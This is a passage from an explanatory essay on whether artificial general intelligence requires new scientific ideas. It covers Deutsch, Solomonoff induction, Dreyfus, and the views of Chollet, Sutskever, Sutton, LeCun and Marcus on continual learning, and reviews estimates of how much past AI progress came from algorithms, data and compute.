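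Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. Deutsch's answer, in *The Beginning of Infinity*, is that he expects AI to arrive in a "jump to universality", so a system that could create explanations at all could create them on any subject. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sets a broader test than a single discovery. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him as saying in January 2026 that an AGI would have to match the best human scientists and artists, and have physical skills as well. Hassabis also thinks proposing a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than proving one, so AI solutions to open mathematical problems did not convince him that AGI was near.

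### Evolution produced minds without a theory

The human brain is a counterexample to the claim that creating a creative mind requires a theory of creativity first. Evolution produced creative minds through genetic variation and natural selection, without anyone understanding how creativity works.

Deutsch considers evolving an AGI from a population of ape-like programs in a virtual world. If the experiment succeeded, he writes, it would be the most immoral in history, because nobody knows how to do it without creating vast suffering. This is a reason not to try the method, but it might still work. "Creative Blocks" makes the more technical objection that an evolutionary program must select the better candidates, and only a judge that can already think could recognise thinking. However, natural selection produced human thinking without such a judge.

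Deutsch's own account of human origins makes his position harder to defend. He thinks creativity evolved because it helped early people copy complicated behaviour. To learn fire-making, a child had to guess why an adult cut a groove in a piece of wood and gathered dry kindling. For hundreds of thousands of years, innovation was so rare that it can hardly have affected which genes survived. If he is right, selection for imitation produced creativity as a by-product.

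Language models also learn by imitation, because they are trained to predict what people wrote. Predicting the next line of a proof or a quarrel may sometimes require guessing what the writer is trying to do. Deutsch can reply that apes copy useful actions without understanding them, and that models may be doing the same in a far more elaborate way. He wrote in 2019 that no AI could imitate new, complex behaviour as our ancestors did. Models have since learned to pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt, but they may not need to understand the task's purpose to do so. Experiments are more likely than philosophy to settle whether models understand what they imitate.

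Deutsch also uses evolution to argue that the missing theory may be small. Humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the information behind this ability must lie in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore finds it plausible that "just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough". In *Creative blocks*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, one participant objects that some of the information might come from the mother's body during pregnancy, or from culture. The differences may also work only in combination with everything the two species share. Even if Deutsch is right that only one idea is missing, AGI would not be an engineering problem, because no one can schedule the discovery of that idea.

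### Training finds methods that nobody designed

Developers routinely build programs whose methods they do not understand. ChatGPT learned English grammar in training, without anyone programming in a complete theory of it, and researchers can explain only part of how the model uses it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes of similar surprises from researchers who evolve programs and artificial creatures.

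Training somewhat resembles Popper's account of learning as trial and the elimination of error, since the model improves by correcting its errors. Deutsch would answer that the model corrects errors only against a target that someone else has set.

Deutsch thinks that fixed target is the problem. He says that chess programs have improved since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 because programmers kept finding ways to confine the search to moves likely to win. An AGI, he argues, would need access to every idea, including ideas about what is worth doing. He thinks external rewards and punishments would be "poison" to it, so he rejects building one with reinforcement learning, which was half of OpenAI's original plan. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a summary of a talk, Deutsch and Siskin say that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

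The description fits chess programs much better than language models. Predicting text is a narrow objective, but doing it well takes some competence in nearly every subject people write about. A language model can play chess, discuss whether the game is worth playing and suggest rules for a new one. It does these things because someone asks it to, so it does not choose its own problems in Deutsch's sense. But choosing problems and creating explanations are separate abilities. A scientist who works only on problems set by her employer can still have original ideas, and a program that is given its problems might also be creative.

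### Can a program guess and criticise?

If thinking is conjecture and criticism, a program might be able to do it by generating many candidate theories and testing each one. A participant in the *Creative blocks* discussion argues that creativity must be a kind of search, guided by experience with similar problems, and that the remaining work is engineering. Another replies that calling creativity "just search" is like calling dark matter "just physics", which may be true but doesn't help anyone decide what to do next.

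A blind search for meaningful text is hopeless, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens, and almost all of them are nonsense. A language model makes the search manageable by giving most of its probability to text that resembles what people write. Deutsch's defenders see this as a limitation. *why i no longer find rationalist ai safety arguments* says that language models "remix" their training data and never originate an explanatory theory. But people also build new theories partly from old material. Darwin, for example, combined what breeders knew about selection with Malthus's writing on population. Until the defenders can say precisely what Darwin did beyond recombining ideas, it will be hard to show that a program can't do it.

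Deutsch accepts that thinking is a search in the broadest sense, but says that the search has no predetermined objective, because people revise their standards as they go. In an interview published as Naval's *David Deutsch* (2023), he gives the example of Galileo, who rejected Kepler's elliptical orbits because Kepler could not explain why they were ellipses. Newton's law of gravity later explained them. A program that scored theories only by how well they predicted the positions of the planets might have accepted the ellipses and stopped there. Its designer could add points for depth or breadth, but would then have supplied part of the creativity.

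Deutsch also denies that every cycle of guessing and testing is creative. In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping onto the handle. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program that works even in unfamiliar places. He also said that a hunting wolf's program would make the next wolf do the same thing in the same circumstances. Repeating the same behavior can't be what separates instinct from creativity, because Deutsch says an AGI could be a deterministic program, and two copies of it would also do the same thing in identical circumstances. He needs to argue instead that animals inherit their knowledge while people create some of theirs. To apply this distinction to a language model, researchers would have to find out whether an explanation it gives was already in its training data, which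 is difficult but not impossible.

### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff found a formal way around the problem of where hypotheses come from: include all of them from the start. In his theory, a hypothesis is a computer program that prints a sequence of data. A program that is k bits long gets a starting weight of 2^(−k), so shorter programs count for more. The total weight of a sequence x is

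M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over every program p whose output begins with x

Equivalently, M(x) is the probability that a computer running a program made of random coin tosses would print output that starts with x. The probability that the symbol b comes next is M(xb) / M(x). Suppose a 100-bit program and a 110-bit program both fit the data so far. The shorter one has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight. If the next observation contradicts the shorter program, that program drops out and the longer one remains.

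The astronomer of 1900 would have had no trouble with this method, because her list would have included a program for general relativity from the beginning. Solomonoff also proved that if a computable process generates the data, the total expected squared error of the predictions stays finite however long the sequence gets.

No computer can carry out the full calculation, because no general procedure can tell whether a program will eventually print more output or run forever without doing so. Time limits make an approximation possible, but there are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits alone, so a practical version needs a way to find the promising ones early. Solomonoff's theory defines an ideal learner but doesn't explain how to find promising programs, which is the ability that Deutsch says nobody understands.

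Participants in the *Creative blocks* discussion suspected that Deutsch did not know of the theory. He responded to it in the 2023 interview with Naval, where he argued that simplicity depends on physics. Measuring simplicity by the length of a program requires assuming a certain kind of computer, and quantum computing changed which things count as simple. Scientists therefore can't choose their theory of physics using a measure of simplicity fixed beforehand.

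Quantum computing is a poor example here, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, though very slowly, and Solomonoff's weights depend on a program's length, not its running time. Switching from one universal computer to another changes the length of the shortest program for any task by at most a fixed number of bits, enough to translate between them. With enough data, this difference stops mattering. But it can be large, and scientists often have to choose between theories with little data, so Deutsch is right that the choice of computer is a real assumption. His argument that the purpose of science is explanation is stronger. A short program could print every planetary position correctly without helping anyone understand why the planets move.

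### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an older argument against AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most AI researchers at the time wrote facts and rules into their programs by hand. Dreyfus, who drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, argued that skilled people mostly do not follow rules. An experienced driver sees when to slow down without working through a list of conditions. Any rule also has exceptions, and so do the rules for recognising them. Dreyfus also objected to researchers' plan to start with "microworlds", such as a table with a few coloured blocks, and then join them together, because he thought common sense doesn't come in self-contained pieces.

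Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules. Neural networks learn from examples instead, so their success supports his view of skill but removes his main reason for doubting AI. He recognised this in later work with his brother Stuart, but they argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs and emotions and had a body like ours. Language models have weakened this argument too, because they have learned a good deal of common sense from text alone.

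Dreyfus thought nobody could write down a theory of everyday understanding, whereas Deutsch thinks programmers need a theory of creativity before they can start programming it. Machine learning got around Dreyfus's obstacle without a theory of everyday understanding, which is some reason to think it could get around Deutsch's too. But it had billions of pages that show common sense at work to learn from, and very few pages record how someone arrived at a new theory.

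## The scientific argument that key learning abilities are missing

Several leading AI researchers also think today's systems lack something essential, but unlike Deutsch, they point to abilities that experiments can measure. People can pick up a skill from a few examples, remember on Friday what a colleague taught them on Monday, and predict what will happen to a glass near the edge of a table. These researchers argue that language models do these things badly or not at all. The dispute is over whether developers can work around the gaps with existing methods.

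### Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence

François Chollet, the engineer who designed the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, gave the most precise statement of the problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence instead as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form:

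intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the task the learner's practice did not cover. Prior knowledge is what the learner started with, and experience is what it took in while learning. The full definition measures all three by the lengths of computer programs, so, as with Solomonoff's theory, nobody can calculate the result exactly.

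In an interview published as Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), Sutskever described two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Suppose both reach the same skill, counted as 1, and both started with knowledge worth 100 hours of practice. The first student has met nearly every type of problem, so say the difficulty is 0.1 for him and 0.5 for the second student. He scores 0.1 / 10,100, or about 0.00001. She scores 0.5 / 200, or 0.0025, which is about 250 times as much.

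The two students are equally good choices for winning programming contests, but an employer filling a job that will keep changing should choose the second. Sutskever thinks today's models are a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

A system could therefore score badly on Chollet's measure and still do most paid work if its developers had trained it on that work. But it would struggle with any occupation that appeared after its training.

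### How much data people and models need

Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Part of the gap is sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gets out of each example. A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 110 million by age 15. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, which is nearly 10,000 times as many. Sutskever grants that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model, but he says teenagers know what they know more deeply and would not make some of the mistakes that models make.

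Children also see, so counting only words understates how much data they get. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. Over a child's 16,000 waking hours by age four, this comes to about 115 trillion bytes. Chinchilla's training text, at about four bytes per token, was under 6 trillion bytes. By this count, the child has had about 20 times as much data as the model. However, most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and blind children learn to speak and reason without it, so vision can't explain most of the difference in learning language.

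Evolution may explain more of it. Sutskever accepts that evolution probably helps people a great deal with seeing and moving, which our ancestors did for hundreds of millions of years. He doubts that it explains their ability to learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people may simply have "better machine learning". His argument is somewhat persuasive, but people can use old abilities to learn new subjects. A person who learns to program already has language, planning and a sense of cause and effect, and evolution could have improved all three.

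Researchers have tried to narrow the gap. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, about as many as the child in the example hears. In the first year, the best entries scored higher than models trained on trillions of words on the competition's tests, which mostly cover grammar and basic language understanding. Better engineering can therefore greatly reduce the data a model needs to learn grammar. The tests did not measure whether a model trained this way could learn a profession, and such a model would know little about the world.

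### Sutskever's age of research

Sutskever divides recent AI history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He says companies loved scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest. He thinks this period is ending because text is finite and the computers are already enormous. Another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but he doesn't think it would transform everything. He expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out".

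Sutskever's evidence is that models are less capable in use than their benchmark scores suggest. He describes asking a model to fix a bug in a program. The model introduces a second bug, and when he points that out, it brings back the first. He suspects that companies choose reinforcement learning tasks partly to raise their scores on the benchmarks they will report at release. If models also generalise poorly, they will do well on those benchmarks and worse on other tasks. This explanation is plausible, but he offered it as a guess.

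Sutskever thinks poor generalisation is a harder problem than delayed feedback in training. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, has compared this to "sucking supervision through a straw". A value function would help by estimating partway through whether an attempt is going well, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever expects value functions to save a lot of computing power. But he says developers can get the same results without them, only more slowly, so they would not fix poor generalisation.

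Developers can reply that they don't need better generalisation if they train on enough different tasks. Suppose paid work contains 10,000 kinds of task, and a good set of practice problems for each costs $1 million to build. The total would be $10 billion, about what Anthropic paid for computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects AGI within a couple of years (quoted in Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*). He admits that it will still be "jagged", meaning much better at some things than others, but thinks it will handle almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

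This may work for tasks that many people do similarly and that a program can score. It is less promising for work that depends on one company's customers and habits. Patel pointed out that a senior researcher can teach a junior one by talking and showing code, without designing a scored exercise for each lesson.

If Sutskever is right, money is no longer the main constraint. He says there are now "more companies than ideas". AlexNet, the image-recognition network he helped create in 2012, needed two graphics processors. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 for any experiment. A company can afford thousands of experiments of that size, but it can't know in advance which of them will matter, so the problem is open science as defined earlier.

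Sutskever says that he has opinions about the missing principle but can't discuss them, because companies no longer share such ideas freely. In July 2026 he said his company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), was focusing on overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. The article also reported that an investment from Nvidia would let SSI increase its computing power tenfold within a year. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* then reported an investor's claim that a launch was days away, and speculation that the model could change its own parameters while reading. By 14 November SSI had still released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch (2026). Sutskever may be right that a principle is missing, but nobody outside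 SSI can check whether he has found it.

### Learning on the job

A language model normally stops learning when its developer releases it. Its parameters stay fixed, and it can use what a user explains only while the explanation remains in the text it is processing. This was one of Karpathy's main complaints in an October 2025 interview with Patel. He compared the parameters to a hazy recollection of the training data, and the text in the prompt to working memory. People seem to move the day's lessons from working memory into longer-term memory, perhaps during sleep, and models have no equivalent. He thought it would take about a decade before an AI agent could work like an employee or an intern.

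Sutskever says that continual learning should change what people mean by AGI. If the term means a system that can already do every job, then a human is not an AGI. He imagines releasing a system more like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to learn, and who becomes a programmer or a doctor through practice.

The usual substitute is to put the information in the model's prompt. Software can save what a user has said and add the relevant parts to later prompts, and models can now read very long prompts. In 2024, Google tested this approach with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. Its researchers gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar manual, a word list and some example sentences in the prompt. The model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

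This is real learning from little data, and it is strong evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat their training. It is less impressive by Chollet's measure, because the trillions of tokens the model had already read count as prior knowledge. The model also has to reread the book each time. Rereading 500,000 tokens of notes on a company adds $4 to every request at Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, although sellers often discount text they have recently processed. Notes are also limited to what someone can put into words, and Dreyfus's experienced driver could not write down how she knows when to slow down.

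The alternative is to keep training the model while people use it. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A network stores many facts and skills in the same parameters, so adjusting them to fit something new can damage what it learned before. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old examples with the new ones, but then they have to store a lot of old data and pay to train on it again.

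In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) taught a language model new facts, then retested it on general-knowledge questions to measure how much it had forgotten. When they let training change every parameter, its score fell by 89%. When they trained only a small add-on to the network, it fell by 71%. Their own method gives the model a large bank of memory slots and changes only the slots that the new facts use much more than ordinary text does. With this method, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well. Learning isolated facts is much simpler than learning a job, but the result suggests that ordinary research can make progress on forgetting.

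Networks can also gradually lose the ability to learn new tasks. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a much simpler, linear network achieves. They largely prevented the decline with continual backpropagation, which repeatedly resets a few of the network's least useful units to random values.

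Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports Sutton's 2026 view that the ideas behind this method make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The picture experiment does not establish this, because it measured how well the network learned each new task, and a network can keep learning new tasks while it forgets earlier ones. The networks were also tiny compared with a language model.

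### Sutton's case for learning from experience

Sutton thinks training on human text is the wrong way to build intelligence. He told Patel in September 2025 that a language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen. A model that predicts the next word of an old web page learns only whether the author wrote that word, whereas an animal that jumps onto a branch learns whether the branch will hold its weight, as it expected. In a July 2026 speech covered in 金's *强化学习之父* (2026), Sutton said that such models have no goals or reward, so they can't judge whether their own actions are good, and that high-quality human data is running out. He sees a new era in which systems learn from the results of their actions and the supply of data grows with their abilities.

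This accurately describes the first stage of training, but the reinforcement learning that follows does give the model a reward. Patel argues more broadly, in an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, that imitation can give a model enough ability to start learning from experience. He compares human text to fossil fuel, which is not renewable but was still useful for building an industrial civilisation. One of the successes Sutton cited in his speech, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system AlphaProof, supports Patel's argument. AlphaProof learned from its own attempts at proofs, but it began with a language model pre-trained on existing text.

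Sutton replies to this with the "big world hypothesis", which he shares with his former student Khurram Javed. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes it as the idea that the world is too large for any model to learn everything in advance. A model therefore has to keep learning wherever it is used. According to Sequoia Capital, the pair call synthetic data, which models or simulators generate, "a big mistake" for the same reason. A simulator of office work, for example, contains only the problems its designers thought of.

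The hypothesis is almost certainly true, but it doesn't establish how much a useful system needs to learn after release. Mathematics barely changes from one month to the next, so practice before release can teach a system much of what it needs. A system working for a sales team has more to learn after release, because the team's customers, products and rivals change all the time. Patel accepts much of Sutton's picture in the long run, but he expects language models to reach AGI first and then build systems that follow Sutton's vision.

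Sutton and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, in July 2026 to pursue their alternative. The company is named after OaK ("options and knowledge"), a design in which an agent sets itself smaller problems, learns a skill for solving each one, and uses these skills to plan in large steps. Sutton admitted that month that he can't build OaK yet, and said that AGI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*).

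### LeCun and models of the physical world

LeCun thinks that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. Before he left Meta, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models), as quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. He wants AI systems to have a world model, which predicts how an action would change a situation. A robot with a good world model could simulate several movements and carry out the best one.

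Video is the obvious source of data, but it is harder to predict than text. A language model can give a probability to each of 50,000 possible tokens, whereas nobody can list the possible next frames of a film of a windy street. A program that tries to predict every leaf uses most of its capacity on details that don't matter. LeCun proposes using one network to turn each scene into a short list of numbers, and a second to predict the numbers for the next scene. The first network learns to leave out what the second can't predict, so the system should keep the path of the cars and ignore the leaves.

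Meta tested this design with V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025. The company trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then on 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. The system could then control arms in two laboratories that it had no data from, where it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in 65 to 80% of attempts. This is good evidence that watching video can greatly reduce the practice a system needs to control a robot. However, the failure rate is too high for warehouse work, and the result is not evidence that language models can't acquire a world model.

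LeCun has also argued that language models must become unreliable over long answers. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake that ruins the answer, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 10,000-token answer has almost none. This calculation assumes that errors can't be corrected, but reasoning models now regularly reach correct solutions after writing tens of thousands of tokens, because they can detect and correct their mistakes.

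Sutton also wants world models, but he criticises colleagues who treat them as simulators of low-level physics. He says a model of the world should be able to answer questions such as whether taking a certain job would make you happy. Language models may have the advantage on such questions, because people have written far more about jobs and happiness than they have filmed.

### Marcus and reliable abstract reasoning

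Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued since 1998 that neural networks fail when a problem differs from their training data. In an early example, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, but used only even numbers, which end in 0. A person who sees 1010 copied as 1010 and 0110 as 0110 will copy 1111 as 1111. The network typically produced 1110. The last digit was always 0 in training, so the connections from that input never changed, and the network learned to always output 0 in that position. It had learned a rule that fitted its examples instead of the general rule of copying each digit.

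A current language model can do this exercise easily, but Marcus argues that the same weakness reappears on tasks that the training data does not cover. In a talk that Buntz reports on, Marcus described models that could not label the parts of an elephant or that drew five hands when asked for three. Such failures show that the models were unreliable, but the examples go out of date quickly and do not show that the weakness is permanent.

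Marcus wants hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules. A rule for copying works on every number, including those no one has tried. Developers have already moved some way in this direction. A model that has to multiply large numbers can write and run a short program, which will be right even if the model's own arithmetic is not. Running programs helps with calculation and with checking proofs, but it helps less when the hard part is deciding which rule applies, as in a legal dispute.

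He is less convincing on the pace of progress. In the same talk, given in October 2025, he said that scaling had begun to fade, and cited the disappointing reception of Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. But the top score on Epoch's index has kept rising since GPT-5, which counts against the claim that improvement is running out. It doesn't refute his argument about unfamiliar problems, because benchmark scores can rise while reliability lags behind.

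### How much new science each position requires

Of the researchers who make this argument, Karpathy sees the least need for new science. He described the remaining problems as difficult but tractable, and estimated that solving them would take a decade. His view is close to the claim that AI progress needs only engineering, but with a slower timeline, although "tractable" is a judgement about problems that nobody has yet solved.

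Sutskever wants at least one new principle of learning, but he would keep neural networks and large computers. He told Patel that a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away. He takes the human brain as proof that such a system is possible, but says neurons will be harder to match if they do more computation than scientists think.

LeCun would replace the language model at the centre of the system with a different kind of predictor. Marcus would add explicit rules, and so would Chollet, who co-founded the laboratory Ndea in 2025 to combine neural networks with a search for short programs. The components of these systems exist, but there is no evidence that any combination of them learns as broadly as a person.

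Sutton calls for the largest changes. When he founded Oak Lab, he said current deep learning was "weak and inefficient" and needed "fundamentally new ideas", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. He still thinks language models account for about a quarter of intelligence. His timescale is almost the same as Sutskever's, even though he expects to rebuild much more. Such wide ranges mostly reflect uncertainty and don't show that AGI is far off.

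These critics agree that something is missing, but their remedies conflict. Marcus often cites Sutton as a convert, and Sutton has publicly praised Marcus's criticism of language models. Yet Marcus wants to build structure into the machine, which Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* advises against. Such disagreement is normal in unsettled science, but it also means that most of the remedies are probably wrong or unnecessary. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. The experiments on forgetting and on learning from a prompt suggest that at least some of the gaps will narrow without a new theory of intelligence.

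A breakthrough would also affect whether intelligence becomes a cheap commodity. Sutskever expects that if one company releases a system that learns as people do, its rivals will see that it is possible and eventually work out how to build one, and competition will push prices down. He also expects the systems to specialise. One that had spent two years learning litigation would not be interchangeable with a rival that had spent two years learning medicine, and a law firm that had trained its own copy would find it expensive to switch.

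## What past gains in AI came from

If general ability still requires new ideas, it helps to know how much past progress depended on them. Since 2012, developers have spent far more on computing power and learned to get more out of each unit of it. Researchers have tried to determine how much each change contributed to progress, and whether the efficiency gains came from a few large ideas or many small refinements.

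### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Researchers express an improvement in algorithmic efficiency as a compute-equivalent gain. A new method that reaches the same performance with half the training compute has a gain of 2.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated how much algorithms improved each year, using about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They took the Hoffmann team's formula for a model's error, let each parameter and training token count for more every year, and found the growth rate that best fitted real models' errors on standard collections of text. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold improvement each year.

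This rate, compounded from 2014 to 2023, gives a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues caution that this total is an extrapolation, because no two models in their data show a gain of even 10,000-fold. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, and they attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to this growth.

In December 2025 Anson Ho, the lead author of that study, and other researchers published a second estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, this time based on test scores. They used a simple relation:

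capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimating k required models that differed in size but shared a training method, and only three families of models, all Meta's Llama, had enough data. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a year of better algorithms and data raised capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But each family had only four models, and the central estimates of this multiplier from the three families were 4, 5 and 20, with margins of error that run from 1 to 50.

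The two studies also differ on how much spending mattered. On the second study's scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. Better methods alone would have produced about 0.3 units of that, or just over half, though the true share could be anywhere from a fifth to nearly all.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, measured how fast the compute needed to match earlier frontier models falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model had needed to reach each of a series of scores on a combined index of tests. One way of averaging the results for 2023 to 2025 gives a fall of nearly 60-fold a year, and the median gives 16-fold.

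Matching a leading model is easier than building one. A developer can use distillation, which trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by Anson Ho, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. MIRI's rate is therefore good evidence that abilities take less compute to reproduce once someone has reached them, but poor evidence about how much compute it takes to reach new ones.

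MIRI's figures also include gains from later stages of training, which Ho's 2024 study left out, and from longer thinking, which moves some of the compute from training to use. The method is also sensitive to single models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over a year, a fivefold gain each month would be a 244-million-fold gain.

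The statistical approach also has a weakness, because Ho's 2024 formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. This is clearly false, and Ho accepts that it could have seriously distorted the result. After reviewing all the estimates, his best guess is that efficiency has improved about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He admits that this guess might change from one day to the next. Efficiency has almost certainly improved severalfold a year, but nobody has a precise figure.

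### Many small changes or a few large ones

Genewein and colleagues think these gains come mostly from many incremental changes, and less from breakthroughs such as the transformer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes him as saying that companies frequently find gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes about twofold, and very occasionally about tenfold. Six 1.2-fold gains multiply to about threefold, so a company that found one every two months would match the rate in Ho's first study.

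Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* with an ablation study, which removes parts of a system to see how much each contributes. They took a small modern transformer and swapped in older versions of its activation functions (the simple calculations inside each unit), its method of tracking word order, the normalisation that keeps its internal numbers in a stable range, and the schedule and rule for adjusting its parameters during training. Most of the newer versions had improved efficiency less than twofold.

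The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design for language before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Multiplying small improvements can therefore overstate their combined effect. Even with generous allowances for changes they did not test, such as better data, the team could explain less than a 100-fold gain at this scale, far below 22,000-fold.

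They found a likely explanation when they trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. At a fairly high error, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM. At a lower error, which takes more compute to reach, it was 29 times as efficient. The newer components showed no such pattern. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, the team arrived at a total gain of about 3,360-fold:

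| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| From Kaplan's to Hoffmann's balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other changes together | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The changes in the top two rows make up 88% of the total, and their value grew with the amount of compute.

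This makes it hard to separate better algorithms from higher spending. If developers trained ever larger transformers without changing the design, their efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs trained on the same budget, but would not grow at all compared with a basic transformer. Genewein and colleagues may therefore be counting some of the spending twice when they multiply its growth rate by that of algorithmic efficiency. If investment stopped growing, algorithmic efficiency might improve by much less than threefold a year.

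The 72% for the transformer is much less certain than it looks. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the team extrapolated the results to about 100,000 times as much compute. Using an earlier version of the study, Epoch AI reported a total gain of over 20,000-fold at a somewhat larger compute budget. Better tuning might also have improved the LSTMs' results. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two designs' scaling exponents by 25% either way, the two changes that depend on scale still accounted for most of the gain. Ho's 2024 study estimated the transformer's gain at only about 7-fold, roughly 20% of the total, using a formula that assumes the transformer reduces error by the same percentage at every scale.

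The ablation study did not test data, which may account for most of the small improvements. Beren Millidge argues in a post discussed in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for everything that compute does not explain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by combining published model designs with public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. The 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 dataset came from a far larger part of the web, and its builders trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model.

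At the largest budget in the experiment, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better model design reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it only about 15-fold, well below the product of 44, so these gains overlapped too. Patel and Han note that careful filtering probably helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for useless text. Many changes to model design were also meant to stop very large training runs from failing, a benefit that a small experiment doesn't measure.

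These results suggest that both views are partly right. The gains from model design seem to have come mostly from the transformer, while the gains from data came from years of collecting, filtering and testing. The data work is engineering by almost any definition, since a team can try a filter, train a small model and keep the filter if the scores go up. This work has a limit, because most of these datasets are drawn from the same web archive.

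### The transformer

An LSTM reads text one word at a time, updating a running summary. Each step needs the result of the one before, so the work is hard to divide among many processors. In 2014 researchers added a mechanism called attention to translation networks, which let the networks look back at every word of the original sentence and give more weight to the relevant ones. "Attention Is All You Need", a 2017 paper from Google, kept attention and dropped the running summary. In training, its network could process all the words of a passage at once, which suited the graphics processors that companies were already buying.

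Attention, parallel hardware and the basic training method therefore all existed before 2017. The discovery was that attention could work without the running summary. Ho and colleagues cite a comparison in English–French translation in which a 2017 transformer, built this way, matched a 2014 network with 61 times less compute.

Nobody could have predicted this from spending. A forecaster with perfect data on LSTMs could have worked out how much a larger LSTM would improve, but could not have used that data to foresee a better design. Small experiments could also have misled researchers, because older networks are sometimes more efficient than transformers at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers may need a lot of compute just to recognise a better design.

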